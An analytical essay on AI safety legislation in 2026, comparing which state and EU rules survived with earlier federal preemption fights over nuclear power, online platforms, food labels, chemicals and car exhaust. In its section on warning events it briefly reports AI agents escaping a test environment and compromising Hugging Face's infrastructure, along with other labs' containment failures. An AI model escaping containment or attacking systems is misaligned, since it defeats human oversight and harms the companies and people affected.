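Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) keeps the outside audit requirement that California and New York had dropped, with audits required every year from January 2028. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026.

No House member voted against the bill, even though no AI catastrophe had happened in Illinois or anywhere else. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that politicians won't act on catastrophic risk until there are victims.

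The bill also fits poorly with the cost explanation, because the audit it requires is a real burden. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued that there weren't yet enough credible auditors. But the NYU Stern Center notes that Anthropic and OpenAI stayed out of the industry's campaign against the bill. Without two of the leading developers, the opposition was weaker than it had been against SB 1047.

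Legislators also made the audit easier to accept. The Daily Herald reports that amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the safety group Secure AI and the state's emergency agency. The amendments clarified who could act as an auditor and how developers could protect trade secrets, moved the audit date from 2027 to 2028, and made clear that private citizens couldn't sue.

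The audit is also fairly narrow. An auditor checks whether a company has substantially complied with the law's transparency section, including its duty to follow its own safety framework. Nobody has to decide whether that framework is good enough, so a company with a weak one could pass every year by following it.

Two other clauses reduce the burden on companies. One lets a developer comply with the Illinois law by declaring that it will follow a federal standard, if that standard has equivalent incident reporting and audits. The other prevents the state's cities and counties from regulating frontier models, although Illinois objects to a federal ceiling on its own laws.

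Audits give a clearer comparison than whole bills because the same duty appeared in bills about different harms. Six of the state bills discussed here included an outside audit at some stage. Four concerned catastrophic risk (SB 1047, SB 53, RAISE and SB 315) and two concerned children (AB 1064 and SB 243). Newsom vetoed SB 1047 with its audit still in it, and legislators cut the audit from four of the others, including both children's bills. Only Illinois enacted an audit requirement, in SB 315.

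### What Europe delayed, kept and added

The European Union's AI Act covers all these harms in one law, so the 2026 changes to it show what politicians did when they reopened the whole subject. The European Commission proposed the changes in November 2025, mainly to give businesses more time.

The largest delay was for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, deciding who gets credit or marking exams. Duties that were due to start in August 2026 moved to December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. Companies also got a few extra months to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content from systems already on sale.

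The EU left the main duties for the most capable general-purpose models in place. According to CSIS, developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against theft. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on schedule a year later.

The EU also added a ban on AI systems that make images of child sexual abuse or sexual images of real people without their consent. The idea gained support after users of xAI's Grok produced such images in large numbers at the start of 2026.

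Europe added a ban on a harm with known victims, delayed its rules on discrimination, and kept its rules on catastrophic risk. The salience explanation predicts the ban, but it also predicts that duties on frontier developers would be among the first to be cut. The European result looks more like Colorado's, where the rules at risk were those that applied to ordinary employers and banks. Thousands of European businesses use high-risk AI. Only a few companies train the largest models, and most of them had already signed a voluntary code that explains how to comply.

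That code is also weak on outside evaluation. A developer can skip the evaluation if its model is similar to one already considered safe, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. Europe therefore kept its frontier duties partly by not making them very demanding.

Another possible explanation is whether a rule has already taken effect. The EU postponed duties that hadn't begun and kept the ones companies were already following. Colorado's law never took effect either. Once companies have hired staff and written documents to comply, repeal saves them less, and they may not want rivals to be excused. The EU's official reason for the delay was that technical standards weren't ready, which also mostly affects new duties.

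If timing matters this much, the Illinois audit requirement is more exposed than its 110–0 vote suggests. It doesn't take effect until January 2028, so Congress or the state legislature could remove it before any company has paid for an audit. SB 53, by contrast, has been in force since January 2026.

### How much ten bills can prove

The table compares what each explanation would predict for the ten American bills with what happened. "Passes" means that the bill becomes law.

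| Bill | Expected if the kind of harm decides | Expected if cost decides | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Passes | Passes | Became law |
| ELVIS Act | Passes | Passes | Became law |
| SB 243 | Passes | Passes | Became law after losing its audit |
| AB 1064 | Passes | Fails | Vetoed |
| GUARD Act | Passes | Fails | Through committee; awaiting a Senate vote in June 2026 |
| Colorado AI Act | Unclear: present harm, few visible victims | Fails | Became law; replaced before it took effect |
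| SB 1047 | Fails | Fails | Vetoed |
| SB 53 | Fails | Passes | Became law after losing its audit |
| RAISE Act, final text | Fails | Passes | Became law after losing its audit and its ban on unsafe release |
| SB 315 | Fails | Unclear: an audit, but a narrow one | Became law |

Cost to industry predicts which AI bills pass better than the kind of harm does. In the three finished cases where the explanations clearly disagree (AB 1064, SB 53 and RAISE), cost predicts every outcome correctly and the kind of harm predicts none. The kind of harm also gives the wrong prediction for Illinois.

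The four California bills are the best evidence because the same governor decided them all. In each pair, he signed the bill that would cost industry less and vetoed the other. But choosing one bill from each pair at random would produce the same result a quarter of the time. The decisions also reflect the judgement of only one governor, and most of the leading AI companies are based in his state.

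New York and Illinois borrowed heavily from California's frontier law, so the three laws are weaker evidence than they would be if each state had arrived at the idea separately. All three states also had Democratic governors and legislatures, while Republicans wrote most of the federal proposals to override such laws.

Hindsight can also distort judgments of cost, because SB 53 looks cheap once companies have accepted it and SB 1047 looks expensive once they have defeated it. Costly bills may contain more mistakes too, so a governor might veto them for good reasons unrelated to lobbying.

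The cases are also well-known ones, and a sample of well-known bills will contain too many that were vetoed or narrowly survived, and too few that died in committee with little notice. PYMNTS cites a count of 464 state bills since 2025 on chatbot safeguards and on AI in areas such as health care, and most have had little national attention. Frontier bills in Michigan and Massachusetts were still at earlier stages when CSIS compared them in June.

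A proper study would need many more bills. Even if 40% of the bills that cost industry little passed and only 20% of the expensive ones did, researchers would need about 80 of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. There are probably enough state bills for such a study. People who didn't know which bills passed could grade the cost of each one from its original text, and others could record the kind of harm, the number of businesses covered and the start date.

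Three large states have passed catastrophic risk rules, which for now is fairly good reason to think such rules can pass without victims. The bills are weaker evidence that cost decides which duties survive, and they can't show whether Congress will leave the resulting laws alone.

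## What happened with nuclear power, chemicals, modified food and online platforms

State AI laws are too new to show how Congress will treat them in the long run, but older technologies have been through similar fights. If politicians protect known victims and give up protections for everyone else, we would expect that injured people kept their right to sue under state law while state rules to prevent future harm disappeared. Nuclear power followed that pattern, but the other cases mostly didn't. Congress blocked many lawsuits by people who were hurt online. It also let California set its own limits on car exhaust for more than half a century, even though hardly anyone can name a victim of smog.

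### Nuclear safety and California's halt on new plants

The federal government had a monopoly on nuclear technology until the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build reactors under federal licences, but federal regulators kept sole control of radiation safety. In 1959 they told Congress the safety questions were so complex that it was "not likely that any State would be prepared to deal with them". Bullock's argument for federal frontier AI rules relies on much the same claim.

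Some states tried to regulate safety anyway. Minnesota set its own limits on radioactive discharges from power plants, and the courts struck them down in the early 1970s.

In 1976 California halted new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a permanent way to dispose of their waste. The utilities Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison sued in 1978, arguing that federal law preempted the halt. The federal government and the nuclear industry's trade groups backed the utilities, and about thirty states backed California.

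In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development* (1983), the justices reasoned as follows:

1. Congress had split the subject. Washington regulated radiation safety, while states decided whether they needed a power plant, what kind it should be and whether it was worth the money.
2. The federal government occupied the whole field of safety. A state could not even ban new plants on the ground that they were dangerous.
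3. California had an economic reason for its ban. Without a disposal site, spent fuel would fill the storage pools, and reactors might have to shut down at unpredictable cost.
4. The Court would accept that reason without investigating what the legislators really wanted, partly because a state could in any case refuse plants one by one on economic grounds.

The legislators' motives were probably mixed. They passed the halt as an alternative to Proposition 15, a ballot measure that cited harm to California's land and people to justify a similar ban. Voters rejected the measure, but the Court's reasoning suggests that federal law would have preempted it if it had passed, because it was openly about safety.

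Justices Harry Blackmun and John Paul Stevens thought this made no sense. Blackmun wrote for both that a ban should be valid even if lawmakers feared "a core meltdown or other nuclear catastrophe". In his view, federal law controlled how companies built and ran a plant, but a state could refuse to have one for any reason.

Congress had a chance to end California's halt while the case was pending. In 1982 the Senate adopted an amendment declaring that a new federal waste law satisfied conditions like California's. The House removed the amendment, and the bill's manager there said this was "to insure that there be no preemption".

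The ban is now fifty years old. The state's energy commission has never found that a way to dispose of nuclear waste has been demonstrated or approved, according to the bill analysis *AB 2647* (2026) by the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2647* (2026), which the governor signed on September 30, orders a study of advanced reactors but doesn't lift the ban.

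Thirteen other states adopted restrictions, and almost half of the fourteen have removed them since 2016, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *What is a Nuclear Power Plant Construction Moratorium?* (2026). The states that did so wanted more electricity, lower carbon emissions and new jobs. In 2026, New Jersey became the sixth to repeal its ban completely, as Kaufman reports in *New Jersey becomes second state this year to lift its nuclear moratorium*. State politicians changed their minds and ended these bans without Congress preempting them.

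States could therefore still stop a nuclear plant from being built, though they could no longer require it to be safer. This fits poorly with the view that preemption mainly helps industry, since a ban costs a company far more than an extra safety rule.

### Karen Silkwood's estate

A year later, the Court dealt with injuries in the case of Karen Silkwood, a laboratory analyst at an Oklahoma plant where Kerr-McGee made plutonium fuel. Over three days in November 1974, monitors found plutonium on her body and then in her apartment. She died in a car crash the following week. Her father sued Kerr-McGee over the contamination on behalf of her estate, and a jury awarded $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others.

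An appeals court threw out the $10 million award. It reasoned that a penalty designed to change how a plant handles plutonium amounted to safety regulation, and that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety. The federal government sided with the company. But in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that federal law did not preempt the award.

Their main reason was that Congress had created no federal remedy for people injured by radiation, so they found it hard to believe that it had abolished state remedies without saying so. Congress had also discussed such lawsuits when it passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to protect nuclear companies from ruinous claims, and had assumed that state law would decide who was liable. Since punitive damages were an ordinary part of state law, Kerr-McGee had to show that Congress meant to rule them out,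 and it couldn't.

The majority admitted a "tension" between exclusive federal control of safety and state damages for unsafe conduct, but thought Congress had knowingly accepted it. Blackmun argued in dissent that states could not regulate nuclear safety because they lacked the expertise, yet the Court was letting a jury punish a company for failing to meet the jury's own idea of safety. Kerr-McGee had complied with most federal rules.

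The estate never collected the full award. The Court sent the case back for further argument, and Kerr-McGee settled in 1986 for $1.38 million. But the principle survived in *English v. General Electric* (1990), when the U.S. Supreme Court let another nuclear laboratory technician sue her employer under state law for allegedly retaliating against her after she reported safety violations. The Court found that her claim had too little effect on companies' safety decisions to count as safety regulation.

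This is the closest parallel to the FRONTIER Act, which would likewise preserve injury claims but not state safety rules. Silkwood was an identifiable victim, as the hypothesis would predict, but the Court relied on the lack of any federal remedy and the ordinary presumption that state injury law continues to apply, not on sympathy for her. Both reasons would have applied to a less sympathetic plaintiff.

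The Price-Anderson Act supports the hypothesis better. It originally limited total liability for one nuclear accident to $560 million, with private insurance covering up to $60 million and the government covering the rest. If an accident had caused $5.6 billion of damage, the victims would have received about a tenth of their losses unless Congress later voted them more. A single worker's claim would fall far below the limit, so the Act restricted the claims that would follow a catastrophe but left ordinary injury claims alone. Congress has since raised the limit to more than $16 billion.

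States could not make their own safety rules for nuclear power, but Congress provided federal ones. A specialised federal agency licenses each reactor, inspects it and can shut it down. This is at least evidence that the federal government can build a serious regulator when it funds one, which some critics of the FRONTIER Act doubt its new office will become.

### Online platforms and the exception for sex trafficking

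Section 230, enacted in 1996, prohibits treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post, and it bars state claims that are inconsistent with this rule. In 1995, a New York court had ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because it moderated its message boards. Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden thought this would punish companies for trying to keep their services clean. The House adopted their amendment 420 to 4.

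Kenneth Zeran was one of the first people to lose a claim because of Section 230. In 1995 an anonymous user of America Online (AOL) advertised T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave Zeran's telephone number. He received so many threats that he couldn't use his phone for business. He asked AOL to remove the posts, but more appeared, and he sued. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred his claim even though he had told AOL about the posts.

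Zeran was easy to identify as a victim because the post included his phone number. Section 230 still preempted his claim, and Congress created no federal remedy to replace it. Copyright owners did better because the same 1996 law didn't limit intellectual property claims. The film and music industries were organised before the internet became popular, while people like Zeran didn't yet know they would be victims. This favours the view that claims survive preemption because the victims are organised, rather than because of the kind of harm.

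Victims of sex trafficking eventually won an exception to Section 230. Traffickers had advertised women and girls on Backpage, a classified advertising site. Three young women who had been sold through the site as minors sued Backpage, and in 2016 an appeals court ruled against them because of Section 230. A Senate investigation then found that Backpage had edited advertisements to hide signs that the person being sold was a child.

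Congress responded with a law usually called FOSTA. The House passed it by 388 votes to 25 in February 2018, and the Senate by 97 to 2 in March. It lets trafficking victims bring certain federal claims against websites, and lets states prosecute websites for conduct that would also break federal trafficking or prostitution law. It also made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote prostitution. Large internet companies had opposed an early version, but their trade association endorsed the bill in November 2017 after the sponsors narrowed it.

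FOSTA did less for victims than the votes might suggest. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2021 that prosecutors had brought only one case under the new criminal provision in three years, and that no victim had received damages under that section. Prosecutors hadn't needed the provision against Backpage, which the government seized under older laws a few days before President Trump signed FOSTA. GAO also found that many sites had moved abroad, where investigators had more difficulty getting evidence.

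The right to sue also proved narrow. In 2022 a federal appeals court dismissed claims against Reddit over sexual images of children, holding that victims must show that the website itself knowingly took part in trafficking or benefited from it, not just that its users broke the law there.

FOSTA may also have hurt people it wasn't aimed at. Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf surveyed sex workers for *Erased* (2020), and about a third of those who worked online reported more violence from clients after the law passed. Many had used websites to screen clients before meeting them. The respondents were volunteers recruited through sex workers' own networks, so the figure can't be generalised. Nobody has a good count of trafficking before or after the law, either.

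FOSTA is the best example of voters' attention overcoming preemption, but this first major exception to Section 230 came 22 years after the law passed and covered only one group of victims. A company facing a federal ceiling on AI rules might reasonably expect Congress to pass the ceiling while most of the victims are still unknown, and to amend it later only for the most shocking cases.

### Vermont's food labels

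In 2014 Vermont became the first state to unconditionally require labels on genetically modified food. Maine and Connecticut had similar laws, but theirs would take effect only if enough neighbouring states passed them too. Food manufacturers sued Vermont and lost the first ruling. They also asked Congress to preempt state labelling laws, arguing that they couldn't run separate supply chains for each state.

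The harm from eating modified food was about as speculative as any that legislators regulate. A 2016 National Academies review found no evidence that the modified crops on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. Supporters of labels also argued that consumers had a right to know whether their food was modified. Polls regularly found that around nine in ten Americans wanted labels, but few of them voted on the issue.

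Congress first tried to override the state labeling laws. In July 2015 the House voted 275 to 150 for a bill that would have barred states from requiring labels and made federal labeling voluntary. A similar proposal failed in the Senate in March 2016, with 48 of the 60 votes it needed. Vermont's law was due to take effect on July 1, and large companies such as General Mills had begun labeling products nationwide because this was simpler than making separate packages for one small state.

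The industry then accepted a mandatory federal standard. The Senate passed it 63 to 30 and the House 306 to 117, and President Obama signed it on July 29, 2016, four weeks after Vermont's law took effect.

The federal version was weaker. Companies could replace words on the package with a code that shoppers scan with a phone. The Agriculture Department could audit a company's records and publish the results, but it could not fine the company or recall the food. The department's rules also exempted highly refined products, such as sugar and oil, if nobody could detect modified genetic material in them, until a federal appeals court found fault with that exemption in October 2025.

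The most serious weakness was the gap between preemption and the federal labeling duty. Congress preempted the state laws immediately but gave the department two years to write its rules. The department finished them in December 2018 and required companies to comply from January 1, 2022, so for almost five and a half years companies had no binding duty to label modified food anywhere in the United States. The FRONTIER Act has the same design, though its planned gap is about a year.

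Vermont probably still got more than it would have without passing a law. The House had offered only voluntary labels in 2015, and the industry accepted mandatory ones once the alternative was Vermont's law. The labels may have helped the companies that fought them. Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk found in a 2018 *Science Advances* paper that opposition to modified food fell by 19% in Vermont after labelling began, compared with the rest of the country.

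### Toxic chemicals and Proposition 65

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 was meant to let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict dangerous chemicals, but it required so much evidence that a court overturned most of the agency's asbestos ban in 1991. States filled the gap with their own restrictions on flame retardants, plastics ingredients and other chemicals. By the 2010s, chemical manufacturers wanted a stronger federal law that would preempt the state rules.

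Congress passed one in June 2016. The House vote was 403 to 12, and the Senate approved the final bill by voice vote. The EPA now had to review chemicals already on the market, under deadlines and without weighing costs when it judged the risk. In return, states lost some power, one chemical at a time:

- While the EPA evaluates a high-priority chemical, which can take up to three and a half years, states generally can't add new restrictions on the uses it is studying.
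- Once the EPA restricts the chemical or finds it safe, state restrictions covering the same risks and uses generally fall.
- States can ask for a waiver, and they can still require companies to report or monitor what they use.

The law also protected older state rules. Restrictions that a state had imposed before April 22, 2016 stayed in force. The law also protects anything a state does under a law that was in effect on August 31, 2003, even if the state acts many years later. This second exception covers Proposition 65, which California voters passed in 1986. Proposition 65 requires companies to warn people about exposure to chemicals that cause cancer or harm reproduction, and private citizens can sue to enforce it. A separate clause preserved lawsuits by injured people.

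Harm from toxic chemicals usually shows up in statistics rather than in identifiable victims, because doctors can rarely say that one product caused one patient's cancer. Yet when Congress dealt with state chemical rules and Vermont's food labels in the same summer, the chemical rules survived better. California's senator Barbara Boxer, several state attorneys general and environmental groups fought for the older chemical laws, and companies had been complying with many of them for years. Like the events in Europe and Colorado, both facts suggest that rules already in force are harder to remove.

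The exchange was nevertheless uneven in practice. The EPA named its first ten chemicals in December 2016 and took until March 2024 to finish banning the only form of asbestos still being imported. But because preemption depended mostly on the agency's progress, states lost little while they waited. This is close to Bullock's idea that preemption should match what the federal government actually does.

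### Chemical plants and terrorism

Another chemical law, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), shows what can happen to a rule against catastrophe even without preemption. The standards began in 2007 and were meant to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or attacking the places that hold them. The Department of Homeland Security ranked facilities by risk, and by 2023 it had classed about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 as high-risk. Each had to write a security plan that met 18 standards, covering everything from fences to computer systems, and inspectors were supposed to visit every two years.

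The programme set a federal floor, but its authority lapsed unless Congress renewed it. Congress had extended it four times with bipartisan support, according to HSToday's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess*. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it again. But Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage just before the summer break, and the programme's legal authority expired on July 28, as Axios reported in *So long CFATS for now* (2023).

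GAO's *Chemical Security*, published on September 8, 2026, found the program still lapsed more than three years later. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Homeland Security agency that ran it, can't require companies to report their chemicals, admit inspectors or follow their security plans. In *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security*, CISA instead "encourages facilities to maintain security measures".

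Voluntary help was supposed to fill part of the gap, but it has shrunk too. CISA's chemical security staff fell from 214 at the end of the 2024 fiscal year to 52 a year later. Companies told GAO that they no longer knew whom to call. One said its former CISA contact had coordinated the police, the fire department and a railway company when an illegal campfire spread to the plant's fence.

Companies most miss being able to check whether their workers have links to terrorism, because only the government can search the terrorist watchlist. The programme had checked about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list. It cost about $500,000 a year for roughly eight years, or about $300,000 per match. Being on the list doesn't prove that someone planned an attack, so it is hard to say whether this was good value, but the cost was small. GAO recommended that CISA find a voluntary way to do the checks.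 The department refused, partly because it no longer had the legal framework that CFATS provided.

CFATS fits neither main explanation well. If cost to industry decided which rules survive, CFATS should have survived, since the companies it regulated wanted to keep it. 3E, which sells chemical compliance information, reports that two large trade associations, law enforcement agencies and members of both parties have supported bringing it back, and that a House Republican proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill. CFATS has still not been restored.

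Voters' lack of attention explains the failure better, though only in part. One senator could block the extension in July 2023 because the programme needed a new vote and the Senate was about to go into recess. He could not have kept blocking it for three years if many voters had been angry. More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a facility that uses high-risk chemicals, but no disaster has prompted them to ask why the inspections stopped.

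No one knows how much danger the lapse has added. CISA has not assessed the effect, and its old inspection records are no longer in a form that GAO could use, so a before-and-after comparison may be impossible.

### California's car standards

States have long protected people against air pollution from cars, which is a diffuse harm. California began setting exhaust standards in the 1960s, and carmakers feared that other states would each write their own. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones, but exempted California, which had the worst smog and had acted first. California must ask the EPA for a waiver each time it sets a standard, and the EPA must grant it unless the state fails one of a few tests, such as whether it has "compelling and extraordinary conditions". Since 1977 other states have been able to copy California's standards, so carmakers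 face at most two sets of rules.

The EPA has granted California more than a hundred waivers and related approvals, under presidents of both parties. California's exception to federal preemption has survived serious lobbying even though smog's victims usually can't be individually identified. This suggests that protections against such harms are not always the easiest to trade away.

California had other advantages. It has the largest delegation in Congress and the largest car market in the country, and its permanent state agency developed expertise in the subject. Most of its rules also required carmakers to improve the cars they were already selling, at a cost they could pass on to buyers.

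The exception came under much heavier attack once California wanted to change what the companies sold. In 2008 the EPA refused a waiver outright for the first time, over greenhouse gas rules, but it reversed itself the next year. The first Trump administration withdrew another waiver in 2019, and the Biden administration restored it. By then California was planning to require that all new cars sold in the state be electric, hydrogen-powered or plug-in hybrids by 2035.

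In 2025 Congress cancelled the waiver for that rule and two more waivers for trucks. It used the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn recent federal rules with only a simple majority in the Senate. GAO had advised that the waivers weren't rules under the act. The resolution on cars passed the House by 246 votes to 164, with 35 Democrats in favour, and the Senate by 51 to 44. Trump signed all three resolutions on June 12, and California and ten other states sued the same day.

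Congress left the waiver provision in the Clean Air Act, so California can still apply for new waivers. But the Congressional Review Act forbids an agency from reissuing a cancelled rule in substantially the same form. An exception that had lasted 58 years has therefore become much less reliable. The victims of air pollution are no harder to name than they were in 1967, but the cost to industry has changed, and climate policy divides the parties in a way that smog once didn't.

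### How the six cases compare

| Case | Who sought preemption | What survived at state level | What replaced the displaced rules | Whether it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Electricity companies and the federal government | Injury claims; power to refuse new plants on economic grounds | Federal licensing and inspection | Yes; many states have since dropped their bans themselves |
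| Online platforms | Internet companies and sponsors from both parties | At first, few claims over users' posts; from 2018, some trafficking prosecutions | Nothing in 1996; narrow federal claims for trafficking victims in 2018 | The immunity had no major exception for 22 years |
| Modified food | Food manufacturers | No labelling laws | A weaker federal label, after a gap of over five years | Yes, with changes by the courts |
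| Toxic chemicals | Chemical manufacturers | Older restrictions, Proposition 65 and injury claims | EPA reviews, one chemical at a time | Yes, though the federal reviews have been slow |
| Chemical plant security | Nobody; the federal programme was a floor | States' power to require more | Voluntary help, since cut back | No: lapsed in July 2023, and still lapsed in September 2026 |
| Car exhaust | Carmakers | California's standards, and copies in other states | Federal standards elsewhere | For 58 years, then Congress cancelled three waivers |

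Whether a harm has known victims does not reliably determine what survives preemption. Victims kept their claims in the nuclear and chemical cases, mostly lost them online, and played little part in the other three cases. A federal replacement was more likely when states already had rules that industry wanted to escape, as with food labels, than when Congress acted before the states had done much, as with online platforms. Frontier AI is now closer to the first situation, because three states have passed laws.

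Two of the cases, nuclear power and chemical plant security, involve catastrophic risk in the sense that frontier AI bills use. Congress created a permanent federal agency for nuclear safety, but the chemical security rules, known as CFATS, were temporary and Congress had to keep renewing them. The nuclear industry also could not operate without federal licences, so Congress could not simply let the licensing system lapse. A chemical plant can keep running without CFATS, and an AI developer could likewise keep training models if a federal frontier AI law expired.

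Six well-known cases are a poor sample, however, and a different six could support the opposite conclusion. In 2005 Congress gave gun manufacturers broad immunity from lawsuits over shootings, though the victims were known and their families were often well organised. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device barred a lawsuit by a patient whose heart catheter had burst. Adding those two would make injury claims look much weaker than the nuclear cases suggest.

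The cases also differ in who decided them. Judges interpreting a 1954 law settled the nuclear disputes, while legislators voted on food labels and car exhaust, and judges and legislators respond to different pressures. A federal commission on relations between the states and Washington had counted 439 significant preemption laws by 1992, so a larger study, like the one the AI bills need, would also be possible here.

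## Whether a warning event can take the place of victims

The anti-terrorism rules for chemical plants lapsed partly because no attack had given voters a reason to ask about them. Frontier AI caused no mass casualties in 2026 either, but several alarming incidents changed what the White House and some members of Congress were willing to do. But by early December, Congress had passed no law imposing binding safety duties on frontier developers.

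### How problems gain attention and lose it

The economist Anthony Downs argued in "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972) that public interest in a problem tends to pass through five stages:

1. Experts and interest groups worry about the problem, but most people haven't noticed it.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that somebody can fix it.
3. People learn what a fix would cost and who would have to pay.
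4. They get discouraged or bored, and another problem takes over the news.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, though programmes founded during the alarm often survive.

Downs expected this cycle when a problem hurts only a minority, powerful people benefit from its causes, and the subject stops being exciting. Frontier risk meets the first two conditions, since it has hurt hardly anyone so far and large companies profit from the work that creates it. But it may stay exciting for longer than most problems, because developers keep releasing more capable models, which give journalists new stories.

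Alarm often fails to produce a new law, and John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) helps explain why. A law needs a problem that officials recognise, a worked-out proposal, and officeholders who want to act. These usually develop separately. When they come together, a "policy window" opens, and advocates with a proposal ready can use it. The window closes if attention moves on or the people in office change. It can also close because officials think they have already dealt with the problem, so a half measure can hurt a bill as much as open opposition.

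In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. He compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that such events mattered most where organised groups were ready to use them. Earthquakes led to more policy debate than hurricanes because seismologists and engineers had organised to promote safety measures, and no comparable group existed for hurricanes.

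The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 is a close parallel to the AI debate. Congress had argued about oil spill liability for more than a decade, and one of the main obstacles to passing a law was whether it should preempt stricter state laws. After the tanker ran aground in Alaska, environmental groups and coastal states used the outrage to break the deadlock. In August 1990, both chambers unanimously approved the final Oil Pollution Act, which let states keep stricter liability rules.

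That spill did visible damage. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 is a better example of a warning, because part of a reactor core melted but nobody suffered a detectable injury. Critics of nuclear power could call it a narrow escape, and the industry could answer that the containment had worked. The accident still led to binding rules on operator training, control rooms and emergency planning. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already licensed every reactor, so it could impose most of these rules itself. No federal agency has similar power over AI models, so Congress would have to pass a law for a warning about AI to have the same effect.

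### Mythos, Fable 5 and the escaped agents

In early 2026 the White House was still opposing even mild frontier AI rules from its own party. Utah's HB286, a Republican bill, would have required AI companies to report publicly how they test for severe risks to children and the public. According to an opinion piece in Deseret News, the White House called the bill "unfixable" in a one-sentence memo to state lawmakers. The bill combined child safety with catastrophic risk, as some campaigners recommend, but this did not protect it.

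Anthropic announced Mythos in April. The model had not hurt anyone, but its cyber capabilities alarmed officials who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI, according to Bullock. The White House issued an executive order for a voluntary programme in which the National Security Agency would lead tests of frontier models' offensive cyber capabilities before release. Senior officials also considered mandatory licensing, similar to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of new medicines.

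Mythos also helped to produce a bill. Jay Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat to join him on legislation preempting state AI laws, and Lori Trahan wrote that Mythos's capabilities motivated her to support such a bill. This is close to what Kingdon describes, since Obernolte was already working on a proposal when the announcement gave Trahan a reason to accept a version of it. It is also the most direct evidence that a warning can substitute for victims, though it relies on a politician's account of her own motives.

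The administration went beyond voluntary testing on June 12, when it used export controls against Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos. A warning therefore led to a binding federal restriction in about two months. But it applied to one company's model and created no lasting duties for anyone else.

In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By late August, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had also disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, according to LawAI (2026). LawAI held a public discussion of these failures with a member of Congress as keynote speaker. Hugging Face was an identifiable victim, but voters were unlikely to grieve for it. Obernolte and Trahan had already published the first draft of their bill in early June, so the July incident can't be why they wanted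 one.

By Birkland's account, these events had good prospects, because safety groups had money and state legislators had already written laws that Congress could copy. But the public learned about most of the danger from the companies that built the models, which made the warnings easier to dismiss than oil on a beach, even when they went against the companies' interests. In September, leaders of frontier developers were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. President Trump called the issue a "hoax".

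### What voters agreed with and what they voted on

Large majorities of Americans want stricter rules on AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from late September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% would require developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats agreed that AI is developing too fast.

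Much of this agreement came before the warnings. In February, two months before Mythos, Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that voters already preferred regulation even if the country might lose its lead. When Quinnipiac asked in September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, 53% said more harm, little different from the result in March. The events of 2026 may have raised the more specific fear of losing control of AI, but they seem to have changed the public's general view much less than they changed some officials' views.

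Agreement is also a poor guide to how people vote. In a survey after the midterms, Brent Buchanan of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, found that only 1% of voters named AI as what drove their vote, the lowest share for any option. The same voters placed AI companies and data centres among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on, according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

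Suppose AI decides 1% of votes and 80% of those go to whichever candidate is tougher on the industry. That candidate gains 0.8% of the total vote and the opponent gains 0.2%, so the margin moves by 0.6 percentage points. This could decide a very close race, but not most others. A senator who trades away a frontier law has little to fear from a shift that small, even if most of the state disagrees with the trade.

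The 1% figure probably understates AI's influence, because a voter who blames data centres for a higher electricity bill may have answered "cost of living". Other surveys have a similar problem. When Reuters/Ipsos (2026) asked in August for the country's most important problem, 22% chose the economy and jobs. AI wasn't listed separately in the results, and at most 7% could have named it under "other", but people who feared losing their jobs to AI may well have chosen the economy. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy also topped Gallup's list of voters' priorities before the election, followed by healthcare and the Iran war.

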